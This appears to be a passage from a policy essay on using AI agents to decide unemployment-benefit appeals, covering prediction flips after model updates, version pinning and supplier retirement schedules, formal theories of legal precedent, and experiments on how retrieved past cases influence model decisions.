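If an agency knew which decisions an update was likely to make worse, it could check just those. Sheng and Lu tested two kinds of warning signal. One kind comes from a single version of the model, such as its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen answer. The other compares the two versions, for example by measuring how much the probabilities they assign to the same text differ.

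The researchers scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong, as riskier than a random answer that is not a negative flip. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the main multiple-choice test, the new version's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on questions the old version had answered correctly, but only between 0.59 and 0.63 on all questions. An agency with a live appeal doesn't know whether the old version would have been right, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

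On harder maths and on programming, comparing the old and new versions often helped identify flips that confidence missed. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one. Low confidence in the old version was a fair warning of flips on multiple-choice questions but a weak one on programming, so an agency that rechecked only the old version's low-confidence decisions could miss many flips. Most of these signals also require access to the model's internal calculations, which suppliers of closed models don't provide.

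### Practices nobody wrote down

An update can also change how a system handles matters its instructions don't cover. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and included only some of them in each set of instructions. In 41 per cent of cases, the models met the missing requirements more than 98 per cent of the time.

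Models were less likely to keep meeting unstated requirements than stated ones after an update. Across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o, between May and August 2024, made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Newer models have replaced all of these and may behave differently.

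Suppose the agency's instructions tell the system to consider the length of the delay and the reason for it, but don't mention promised phone calls. The old version happened to treat waiting for a call as a good reason, so Webb won. Nobody at the agency chose that practice, so nobody would think to test whether the new version keeps it. The agency could add the practice to the instructions once it came to light, but it can't write down everything, because Yang and colleagues found that models followed instructions less well as the list grew, with accuracy falling by up to 19 per cent.

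### How close are these tasks to an official's work?

Among the large comparisons, relevance grading is the closest match to deciding an appeal. The assessor reads a text and judges it against a written standard, much as a referee decides whether an excuse is good enough. But the assessor doesn't weigh testimony or interpret a statute, and a grade of 2 instead of 3 counts as an error, whereas a yes-or-no decision on an appeal has fewer ways to change. School maths resembles the mechanical parts of a claim, such as counting the days since a letter. Programming has little in common with either the judgement or the mechanical parts, and the hard multiple-choice questions mostly show how unstable a model is when it is close to guessing.

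Model versions may agree much more when the law is clear. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had also decided. They varied whether the precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed the precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, and tests on many other models largely confirmed this result. This is encouraging for an agency that changes models, but it comes from a single case in which the precedent clearly supported or opposed the conviction.

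None of these studies measured flips in benefit decisions, so an agency has to measure its own. It should also measure flips when it changes other parts of the agent. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies the negative flips that follow replacing the search component. Yao and colleagues found that retrieved past cases influence models from the same family to different degrees.

### How long can an agency keep a version?

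The simplest way to avoid flips is not to update the model. The agency names an exact version in its software and keeps using it, which developers call pinning. The supplier mostly decides how long that works. The table draws on the rules and retirement dates published by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers Amazon's cloud service.

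| Supplier | Usual notice | Time in service | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | GPT-5: 16 months | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1: 12 months | Requests fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | Same day for Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 8 weeks | Requests go to the successor |
| Microsoft (Azure Government) | At least 60 days | Normally 18 months from commercial launch | Automatic upgrade or failure |
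| AWS (newer models) | 6 months or 45 days | Set model by model | Requests fail |

Most commercial versions therefore last between one and two years. Providers can give less notice than the rule suggests. OpenAI makes an exception for safety and compliance, and it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months in advance.

Google's practice makes pinning unreliable on its developer service. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was sending requests for that version to 3.8 Flash. Software that named the exact version would have kept running, but on a different model. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon as well on 1 December, seven weeks after that model's release. The change from 3.7 to 3.8 was the mildest in Yu and colleagues' test, but its 2.3 per cent loss would still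 mean 230 newly wrong decisions in 10,000. Google Cloud, the platform behind Nevada's tool, has a separate schedule, under which requests to a retired version normally fail. That is safer for an agency than a silent substitution because somebody will notice the failure.

One supplier can keep a model available after another has shut it down. As of May 2026, Microsoft planned to offer GPT-4.1 to US government customers until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's shutdown date. Some suppliers also sell extended access. *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, on the software blog Barking Iguana, lists Amazon's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. An appeal with 20,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token decision would cost 18 cents, which would hardly deter an agency.

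Pinning the model doesn't keep everything around it constant, either. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated its own in July, so an agency that relies on temperature zero may have to stop using it.

An agency that uses an open-weight model can store the weights and run them for as long as it likes, but it needs people to maintain the system and either its own servers or a host that will run the model. Any agency that pins a version also keeps that version's mistakes.

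### Running both versions and checking the differences

Before switching, an agency can run both versions on the same files and compare the results, which roughly doubles the cost of the model during the comparison. Time is a tighter limit than money, because Microsoft aims to make a replacement available in its government cloud about 30 days before the old version retires. It offers the replacement in its ordinary commercial cloud about 90 days before that date, but an agency may not be allowed to send claimants' files there.

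An office with 10,000 cases a year would get only about 820 new ones in 30 days. It can add old files to the comparison, and it should record the old version's decisions on a large set of them well before the retirement date. It could then compare any later version with those records, although it could no longer run the old version on new cases. An agency that keeps an old version only for occasional comparisons also has to check the provider's access rules. AWS, for example, may cut off a customer who leaves a model unused for 15 days once its retirement is scheduled.

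The agency could go further and send every disagreement to a person. If the two versions' errors are independent, that means 1,640 of 10,000 cases. A referee's review in Nevada is expected to take 10 to 30 minutes, so at that rate the work would take between 273 and 820 hours. If the referees always chose correctly, 99.2 per cent of the final decisions would be right. If they chose correctly four times out of five, 95.9 per cent would be right, which is still better than either version alone.

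Comparing the versions works well only when they make different mistakes. If the new version errs only where the old one did, a referee sees just the 200 cases where they disagree, and the 800 that both get wrong go through unchecked. A low flip rate is good for consistency, but comparing the versions then reveals fewer errors.

Sheng and Lu tested a cheaper method that used no people and sent the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old version. In the three examples they reported, selecting questions by the better signal caught between 29 and 40 per cent of the negative flips, compared with about 10 per cent for random selection. But the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one had got right, and only one example showed a clear gain in accuracy. This method also stops working when the supplier retires the old version.

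### Training the new version to agree

A developer can also make agreement part of the training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an approach that starts from a limit on negative flips, either zero or a small fixed rate. Because such a limit is hard to impose directly, developers replace it with a penalty. In simplified form, training then tries to minimise

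error on the correct answers + λ × distance from the old version's outputs.

When λ is zero, the developer ignores the old version. A large λ makes the new version nearly a copy of the old one, including its mistakes if the penalty covers every case. Developers can avoid copying the mistakes by applying the penalty only where the old version was right. For instance, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image classification, uses the old model as a guide for the categories it already handled and a separately trained new model for the added ones. *RAGFlip* mentions another method, which sets the weights partway between those of the old and new versions.

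Few agencies could do any of this themselves. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind need the old model as a reference, and suppliers often keep its weights secret. Training a large model is also expensive. Adjusting a supplier's finished model (fine-tuning) would be cheaper, but from 6 January 2027 OpenAI will not let even existing customers start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform. It will retire models that customers have already fine-tuned when it retires the versions they are based on.

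The agency would also have to decide which old decisions to preserve. For clear cases, it can use the ones it knows were correct. Close calls may have no agreed answer, so training the new version to agree with the old one would preserve whatever the old version tended to do, whether or not anyone at the agency had approved it. Even successful training only makes flips less common across thousands of cases. Ortiz's decision could still flip, and the agency wouldn't know unless it compared her file with Webb's.

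## Can the duty to follow precedent be written as an exact rule?

An agency comparing Ortiz's file with Webb's needs a test for when one decision contradicts another. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have worked on such tests for more than thirty years, mostly using American trade-secret disputes. The best-developed theory comes from the philosopher John Horty (2025), who wanted to explain how earlier decisions can constrain later courts while leaving them free to deal with new situations. His theory makes the comparison exact, but only after someone has reduced each file to a short list of relevant facts, and making that list is most of the difficulty for an AI agent.

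### Two rules of precedent

The items on the list are factors, meaning facts that count in favour of one side. Suppose a claimant called Harris appealed long after the deadline because he had been in hospital, but filed promptly once he was home. The agency accepted his appeal and gave the hospital stay as its reason. Kim then appeals just as late, also after a hospital stay, but she did not file promptly once she was home. Patel's case is like Kim's, except that an official had warned Patel about the deadline.

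| Claimant | Factors for the claimant | Factors against | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | Hospital stay, prompt filing | Long delay | Accepted | Hospital stay |
| Kim | Hospital stay | Long delay | Open | |
| Patel | Hospital stay | Long delay, warning | Open | |

Under the simpler of Horty's two rules, the result model, a precedent forces the outcome of any new case that is at least as strong for the side that won. The new case must have every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent, and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. Someone who had been in hospital, filed promptly and also had trouble reading English would have to win. The rule does not require Kim to win, because she has only one of the two factors that favoured Harris.

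The reason model also takes account of why the agency decided as it did. By accepting Harris's appeal because of his hospital stay, the agency ranked a hospital stay above a long delay, and it has to respect that ranking in later cases. Prompt filing may have helped Harris, but the agency didn't rely on it. Kim has the same hospital stay and the same delay, so the agency must accept her appeal.

Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, treat the result model as a special case of the reason model, which allows one consistency test to cover both. Let F₁ be all the factors in a case that the claimant won and R₁ the stated reason for that decision. Let F₂ and R₂ be the same for a case that the agency won. The two decisions conflict if

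R₁ ⊆ F₂ and R₂ ⊆ F₁,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". In other words, opposite decisions conflict when the reason for each was also present in the other case. If the agency refused Kim because of her delay, Harris's reason (the hospital stay) would be present in her case and her reason (the delay) in his, so the refusal would fail the test.

In the result model, R₁ and R₂ stand for all the factors on the winning side, whether or not the decision-maker mentioned them. R₁ then includes prompt filing, which is absent from Kim's case, so a decision to refuse her passes the test.

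The four factors in the table can combine in sixteen ways. Harris's case controls two of these combinations under the result model and four under the reason model. In general, each favourable factor that the agency leaves out of its stated reason doubles the number of combinations the precedent controls. A precedent also controls more combinations if the claimant won despite many unfavourable factors.

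### Distinguishing a precedent

Harris's case doesn't settle Patel's under either model, because nobody had warned Harris. The agency may accept or refuse Patel's appeal, but under the reason model, a refusal has to rest on something that was not already outweighed in Harris's case.

| Reason for refusing Patel | Was all of it present in Harris's case? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Long delay | Yes | No |
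| Warning | No | Yes |
| Long delay and warning | No, only the delay | Yes |

The agency's choice between the two permitted reasons affects later claimants. Suppose the next person had also been in hospital and received a warning, but filed only two days late. If the agency refused Patel because of the warning alone, it ranked a warning above a hospital stay and must refuse this person too. If it cited both the warning and the long delay, it may still accept the new claim. An agency that wants more freedom in later cases should cite every factor it relied on, although a claimant looking for a clear rule might prefer a shorter reason.

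Neither model lets the agency say it was wrong about Harris. Both bind the agency strictly, though the reason model softens this by defining precisely when the agency may distinguish a new case from an earlier one. An agency that wants only a presumption of consistency can still use the test to find the decisions that need a justification.

The test has to run outside the language model, because putting Harris's case in the model's input does not guarantee that the model will apply Horty's ranking. Yao and colleagues found that the outcomes and the facts of past cases influence models in different ways.

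### Reasons written by a language model

The reason model seems to suit public agencies, which usually have to give reasons anyway. It also doesn't require the stated reason to have caused the AI's output. The agency is bound by the reason it gave Harris, just as people are bound by what they sign.

But two runs of an agent on the same file can reach the same decision for different reasons. If one run accepts Harris's appeal because of the hospital stay, and another because of both the hospital stay and prompt filing, Kim's appeal succeeds automatically only if the first run's decision is the precedent. How much protection Kim gets would then depend on a random choice of words in Harris's letter.

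The result model avoids this problem because it uses only the facts and the outcome, but it protects fewer people. I prefer the reason model with a person approving the stated reason, at least in decisions likely to be cited again. Approving one sentence takes less time than reviewing a whole file. An agency that can't spare anyone for this should probably use the result model, since it would otherwise commit itself to reasons nobody has read.

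### When past decisions contradict each other

Horty's basic models assume that past decisions are consistent with each other, which is unlikely in a real agency. If the rule were to keep the whole set of decisions free of contradictions, one old contradiction would make every new decision impermissible. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* develops an alternative that Horty had suggested, in which a new decision must not add any new contradictions.

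Her example concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change their tax domicile. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but had spent only a month there, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs B had also spent only a month there, but she had a permanent job and a local bank account, and she won because of the job. These decisions conflict because both applicants had a permanent job and a short stay. Mr C now applies with a permanent job and a one-month stay, but he still owns a house in his home country.

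Mr C has to lose, because his only argument is the job, which was not enough for Mr A. Mrs B's success doesn't help him, because she had no house at home counting against her.

Canavotto turns this reasoning into a test. A past decision for the other side is a "defeater" if it conflicts with the proposed one. A past decision for the same side is a "supporter" if its reason is part of the proposed reason and has already outweighed every opposing factor in the new case. The agency may not make a decision that has a defeater and no supporter. Canavotto proves that this test always leaves at least one permissible outcome, no matter how much the past decisions contradict each other.

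The test is also quick. Canavotto's method takes at most one comparison for each past decision that went the other way and two for each that went the same way. An agency checking a proposed refusal against 6,000 acceptances and 4,000 refusals would make at most 14,000 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. Checking every possible pair of opposing reasons would be impractical, because a list of 26 factors gives about 67 million pairs.

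However, the rule is weak where the case base contains an AI agent's own inconsistent decisions. Suppose an agency starts with ten old decisions on appeals exactly like Webb's, made by a model version that accepts such appeals in 90 per cent of runs. There is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten is a refusal. A single refusal on the same facts is a supporter for refusing Ortiz on the same ground, so the agency may refuse her even if the other nine claimants won.

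When both outcomes are permissible but each contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. Ortiz would then win by nine to one. This works well when the outlying decision is a random error, but badly when many decisions copy one mistake, as in the Canadian immigration cases behind Pepa. An agency would do better to clear up contradictions before enforcing the rule, beginning with cases where identical facts led to opposite outcomes.

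### Time and rank

Courts don't usually settle conflicts by counting. They ask which decision is more recent and which court made it. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, show why the facts alone may not be enough, using two trade-secret cases:

- In Case 1, the owner of the secret had taken security measures but had disclosed the secret to outsiders, and competitors could work it out by examining the product. The owner won.
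- In Case 2, the owner had taken security measures and the defendant had used deception, but competitors could again work out the secret from the product. The defendant won.

A third case combines all these factors. Under the result model, Case 1 requires a decision for the owner, and Case 2 requires one for the defendant. Canavotto's rule would permit either outcome, because an earlier case supports each one.

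Di Florio and her co-authors formalise the principle that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) had already described which decisions to remove before applying that principle. A precedent binds only if it came earlier, from a court with authority over the present one. It loses its force if a court with the necessary power has overruled it, or if the court that made it was unaware of a binding precedent (a decision *per incuriam*).

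An agency could use the same scheme, with the state's courts at the top, then its appeal board, then its referees. The *per incuriam* exception would be especially useful for AI agents that rely on retrieval. If the search failed to find Webb's case and the system refused somebody just like him, that refusal shouldn't count against Ortiz. But the agency can apply the exception only if it recorded what the search returned.

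Under the scheme, a later decision that contradicts an earlier one overrules it only if the body that made the later decision has the power to overrule. The UK Supreme Court, for example, usually sits in a larger panel when it overturns its own decisions. A new model version that decides differently after a software update has taken no such step, so without further authority its decision would only conflict with the earlier one.

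An exact rule should also account for when cases are decided. Di Florio and her co-authors treat cases decided on the same day, or even in the same week, as simultaneous, because a court can't follow a ruling it hasn't had a chance to read. A human referee decides few appeals in a day, but an AI agent could decide several hundred overnight. Unless the software updates the case base after each decision, those decisions could contradict one another without breaking the rule.

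### Why whole cases are easy to distinguish

The longer the list of factors, the easier it is to find a difference between two cases. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) illustrates this with a lawsuit over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason, who created the recipe, had taken security measures, and the defendant had obtained it in confidence. The court protected the recipe as a trade secret even though others could easily duplicate it.

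In Bench-Capon's hypothetical new case, as in Mason's, the owner has taken security measures and competitors could work out the secret, but here the defendant got it by bribing an employee. Mason's case ought to help the owner show that the information was a secret. If a program compares whole cases, however, the defendant can object that Mason involved a breach of confidence and not a bribe, even though that difference has nothing to do with whether the information was secret.

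To fix this, Bench-Capon sorts the factors by issue, such as whether the information was valuable, whether the owner kept it secret and whether the defendant used improper means. The program then compares the cases one issue at a time, so the bribe no longer affects the comparison on secrecy. This makes many more precedents usable.

Even then, the result model doesn't require the court to rule against the defendant, because Mason's product was unique and the new one isn't. The court never mentioned uniqueness when it explained why the recipe could be a secret, so under the reason model the security measures were enough by themselves.

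Washington's rule on late appeals already divides the question into how long the delay was, whether it was excusable, and whether it harmed others. Suppose that a claimant won after waiting for a promised call, and that his former employer had told the agency the delay caused it no trouble. Ortiz also waited for a promised call, but her former employer has said nothing. If the agency compares the cases as a whole, hers is weaker and the agency may refuse her. If it compares them issue by issue, the earlier decision settles that waiting for the call was a good excuse, and the agency would have to base a refusal on the length of the delay or the harm to others.

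Sorting by issue can go wrong if the issues are connected. A referee might accept a weak excuse only because the delay was short and nobody was harmed. Applying the finding on the excuse to a case with an eighteen-month delay would give it more weight than the referee intended. The agency can guard against this by stating when a finding on one issue depended on another.

### Deciding what counts as a factor

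All these tests start from a finished list of factors, and the choice of list can determine the result. Kim won under the reason model because her failure to file promptly counted only as the absence of a factor in her favour. Bench-Capon explains that CATO, the teaching program that supplied much of the field's trade-secret catalogue, generally doesn't count such an absence as a point for the other side. If an absence should count, the catalogue needs a separate factor for it. CATO has only one such pair, "security measures", which favours the owner, and "no security measures", which favours the defendant.

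If the late-appeals list included "waited after leaving hospital" as a factor against claimants, Kim's case would contain a factor that Harris's lacked. The agency could then distinguish Harris and refuse Kim. The list is reasonable with or without that factor, but Kim's rights would differ.

Each factor also has to favour one side consistently. Ortiz's phone call to the agency shows that she tried to appeal, which helps her. It also shows that she had read the letter and knew she could appeal, which may not help her. The agency could split the call into two factors, but it would have to do so before deciding her case. If officials could add factors freely while a case was pending, they could avoid any precedent.

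However, the list of factors can't be permanently closed. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, point out that nobody can identify every factor in advance, because new cases bring new ones. They also note that the size of a factor sometimes matters. "Long delay" treats three weeks and eighteen months as the same. Recording the number of days would fix that, but a claimant who filed nine days late would then differ from Webb, who filed eight days late, and the agency could cite the extra day to justify treating the two cases differently. The agency would have to decide which differences matter, perhaps by grouping delays into bands.

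These are policy choices, and an agency can make them openly by publishing the list and the reasons for changing it. A language model can suggest factors that officials have overlooked. But if it draws up the list separately for each case, the exact rule no longer constrains it, because the model then chooses both the facts to compare and the outcome.

### Reading the factors from a file

Even with a fixed list, somebody has to decide which factors are present in each file. Language models can do some of this work well. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), a model extracted outcomes from court judgments in child custody disputes, including whether an appeal court had awarded custody to the father. On that question, it scored between 0.85 and 0.89 over four runs on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Human annotators scored 0.89. But the model was extracting something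 that a judgment normally states, and a claimant's file doesn't state whether the delay was excusable.

Instructions make a difference too. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a project on criminal judgments, found that extraction was not reliable enough when the model was given a general description of what to extract. The model did better when the researchers marked where to look, but it occasionally invented text, so they matched its output against the original. An agency could similarly require a quotation from the file for every factor. That would catch an invented hospital stay but not a real one that the model missed.

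Small errors add up across a list. Suppose a model judges each of ten factors correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. It then gets all ten right in about 60 per cent of files, and in both files of a comparison about 36 per cent of the time. Not every error changes the outcome, but if the model wrongly records that an official warned Kim, the agency is free to refuse her, and if it misses her hospital stay, she can no longer rely on Harris's case. An error in a stored precedent affects every later comparison with it.

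Fungwacharakorn and co-authors tested how far language models could apply precedents written in ordinary prose. They invented credit card applications from a list of ten factors, such as stable employment or missed payments. Each test had ten past cases and five new ones. In one method, a single prompt contained the new case and all the past ones. In the other, the model only checked which factors the cases shared, and a separate program worked out the answer.

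The separate program helped only when the new case had many factors. With few factors, the single prompt did better, presumably because the extra steps gave the model more chances to misread something. The test was also easier than real casework because it included an invented application only if a model could recover exactly the intended factors from it. For some combinations of factors, the model failed ten times in a row.

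It might be possible to look for factors inside the model instead of in its written answers. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) recorded the internal activity of three small open models as they read short passages about trade secrets. Simple classifiers could detect from that activity, almost without error, whether each of CATO's 26 factors was present. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the test doesn't show whether the models had picked up the legal idea or just the usual vocabulary.

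For reverse engineering, CATO distinguishes between information that someone could learn by taking a product apart and information that the defendant did learn that way. In late appeals, "they said they'd call" and "I assumed they'd call" use similar words, but only the first describes a promise.

Some factors depend on whether the decision-maker believes the claimant, as they did in Robles's case. An agent that believes Webb's account of the promised call but doubts Ortiz's can record different factors for them and refuse Ortiz without breaking any rule of precedent. The agency therefore has to check that the agent is consistent in how it finds facts as well as in how it compares them.

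### Several rules can fit the same cases

Even perfect lists of factors leave many cases open. Liu and colleagues' version of Horty's models includes a third outcome for cases where either decision would be consistent with precedent. Suppose Harris's case is the only precedent when Ortiz appeals. The agency has ranked a hospital stay above a long delay but has never ranked a promised call against anything, so either accepting or refusing her appeal would be consistent.

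The agency could try to find a broader principle behind Harris's case. The principle might excuse people who were physically unable to file, in which case Ortiz loses, or anyone who missed the deadline through no fault of their own, in which case she may well win. Harris's case fits both principles equally well, and a model that only continues the pattern of past decisions will apply one without indicating that the other also fits.

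Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, sees the same problem in judging and in training AI models. When several rules fit the past decisions, judges choose between them by considering justice, policy or principle. Caputo argues that models also need something beyond the pattern in their data. For late appeals, the agency would have to ask what the deadline is for, and whether claimants should suffer the consequences of its failure to return a call.

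A person at the agency should answer that question, because the answer will also apply to later claimants. If the agency decides in Ortiz's favor because of the promised call, it will have to do the same for the next person who waits for a promised call, unless that case has a factor against it that hers lacked. The software can identify the cases that need a person's decision by checking whether the existing precedents permit both outcomes.

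## What happens when an AI agent is shown past decisions?

An exact rule of precedent needs lists of factors, which few agencies have. It is much easier to search past cases for similar ones and put them in the model's input. Nevada appears to do this for unemployment appeals. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the state's system searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and previous appeals cases and gives the model the results, rather than relying on a new model trained for appeals.

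Caputo explains that an instruction to be fair can mean many things, but a set of decided cases gives "fair" a more specific meaning, which should make the next decision more predictable. If the search finds Webb's case, the model will have it available when it decides Ortiz's. Whether the model follows it depends on the model, how the agency presents the case, and what else the search returns.

### Precedents against written guidelines

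The best evidence for using past cases comes from content moderation. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) used comments from three Reddit forums, each to be kept or removed, and social media posts that two groups of people had rated for toxicity. Human participants and language models judged new items using either written guidelines or the 15 most similar past cases. Software found these cases by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and selecting the cases whose embeddings were closest to the new item's.

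In the version with past cases, the person or model only judged whether each case applied to the new item. The outcomes of the applicable cases then determined the final decision. In four of the five groups, decisions made this way matched the group's real decisions more often than those made using the guidelines, by 21 to 33 percentage points for the models and 16 to 23 for the humans.

The human participants also gave their own final decision after reading the past cases, which they were free to ignore. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not detectably better than decisions based on the guidelines. The remaining group, a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because its moderators tolerate a lot of ambiguity. Chen and Zhang could not run this comparison on models because the past cases together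 were too long for the input.

This result is encouraging for precedent, but the test favoured it. An answer counted as correct if it matched the group's decision, and the past cases came from the same records. Past cases reflect a forum's unwritten habits, many of which its guidelines leave out. A benefits agency, however, has to apply a statute. If its referees have habitually been too harsh, a system that closely matches their record will be too harsh as well.

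Accuracy also depended on how many cases the search returned. It was erratic with only one to three cases and levelled off somewhere between three and ten cases, depending on the group. An agent that retrieves a single case therefore relies heavily on the search finding the right one.

### Which part of a past case changes the decision?

Yao and colleagues measured how much the facts of a past case and its recorded outcome each influence an AI agent's decisions. They wrote 310 requests for refunds, repairs and similar relief under paraphrased versions of nine real policies. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one to three of four runs, including the complaint about ten minutes of hot water.

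Each request had six near-copies with a few facts changed. Three were clearly stronger, such as a winter stay with no hot water at all, and three were clearly weaker, such as one where the water ran out because the guests had left the tap running for an hour. DeepSeek then decided the original request with either the stronger or the weaker cases beside it. Those cases were all marked "approve", all marked "deny" or shown without outcomes.

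| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Requests approved beside stronger cases | Requests approved beside weaker cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

With no past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5 per cent. Changing the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 33.6 percentage points when the past cases shown were the stronger ones and by 44.6 when they were the weaker ones, an average of 39.1. Approvals rose under all nine policies. In the hot-water example, DeepSeek refused the guest a refund in all six runs when the three weaker cases were recorded as denied, and approved it in all six when the same cases were recorded as approved. One reason it gave for approving was that the advertised hot water "does not function". A referee who read only that reason would not learn that the recorded outcomes had changed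 the decision.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no outcomes were shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 24 percentage points lower beside strong cases than beside weak ones. When shown a stay with no hot water, DeepSeek called ten minutes of it a minor inconvenience. Yao and colleagues suggest that strong cases may draw a model's attention to what the request lacks, even if the rules don't require it. Or the strong cases may raise the standard for approval. The results fit both explanations.

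This could easily hurt Ortiz. Suppose the search returns three cases in which people appealed late because they were in intensive care. The agency accepted all three appeals, but it has removed the outcomes so that the model will decide independently. Waiting for a phone call looks like a poor excuse by comparison.

### Is it wrong to be influenced by the outcomes?

A rule of precedent would require part of DeepSeek's response to the outcomes. Under Horty's result model, an agency that has approved a weak case must approve a stronger one, and one that has denied a strong case must deny a weaker one. Approving a strong case or denying a weak one does not bind the agency in the cases in between.

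A model that followed this logic perfectly, and otherwise decided as if it had seen no past cases, would approve every request shown with weaker cases that had been approved and none shown with stronger cases that had been denied. In the other two situations it would approve 51.5 per cent of requests. Changing the past outcomes from "deny" to "approve" would raise its approvals by 50 percentage points on average, so DeepSeek's 39-point rise is not obviously too large. The comparison is rough because some of the near-copies changed several facts at once, rather than being stronger or weaker in a single respect.

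DeepSeek did depart from this logic when the past cases didn't settle the request. It approved 40.0 per cent of requests when shown stronger cases that had succeeded, and 32.1 per cent when shown weaker cases that had failed. Simple copying can't explain the first figure, because DeepSeek approved requests less often when shown three approvals than when shown no past cases.

But nobody had told the models to follow precedent. They were told to apply the written criteria to the verified facts, and under those criteria an approval of one of the weaker cases was a mistake, so a model that ignored it was following its instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would do if an agency declared its past decisions binding. Eight of the nine policies were also commercial, and the ninth was the US tax authority's rules on relief from penalties.

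It also doesn't show what happens when the past case matches the request in every fact that matters under the policy, as Webb's matches Ortiz's. Every near-copy differed in at least one such fact. A model might follow Webb's outcome more readily than these results suggest, but that would need testing.

### The same past cases, seven models

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with three Claude and three GPT models. They added a second set of near-copies that changed only the fact or facts that made the request a close call. The table gives changes in the approval rate in percentage points. The "outcomes" columns compare recorded approvals with recorded denials, and the "facts" columns compare stronger cases with weaker ones when no outcomes are shown. An asterisk marks a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

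| Model | Outcomes, original copies | Outcomes, narrower copies | Facts, original copies | Facts, narrower copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
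| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The smallest Claude and GPT models, Haiku and Luna, followed the recorded outcomes, while the largest, Opus and Sol, showed no positive effect. Sol moved slightly away from the outcomes with the narrower copies. The requests were close calls for DeepSeek but may have been easier for the larger models, which would give the outcomes less influence. An average near zero can also hide changes in individual cases. With the narrower copies, recorded approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

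If an agency switched from Haiku to Opus to improve its decisions, its precedents could therefore lose most of their influence, even if its instructions and case base stayed the same. The facts of the past cases would still affect its decisions, perhaps more strongly than before.

Instructions only partly controlled the influence of past decisions. When Yao and colleagues warned DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria, the effect of the outcomes fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions reduced the effect only to 29.1. On a separate set of invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason in writing before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points. The study didn't test the instruction an agency would need for precedent, which is to decide as before unless there is a sufficient reason not to.

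Showing a good model past decisions can make its answers worse, even when those decisions are correct. Three people who had not helped write the requests judged some of them from the policy alone and agreed on an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol matched those answers 94.9 per cent of the time when given no past cases. When a keyword search supplied similar cases with the outcomes the policy called for, Sol's agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 19.7. Most of these requests were borderline for people too, so the human answers are open to dispute. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that adding accurate past decisions is harmless.

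### When the agent's own decisions become precedents

The recorded outcomes in a case base can be wrong, and a model that follows them will repeat the mistakes. Yao and colleagues put all their near-copies in one store and let keyword search choose three for each request. Reversing every stored outcome moved DeepSeek's approvals by 24.9 points towards the false outcomes. The shift was still 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. The researchers detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

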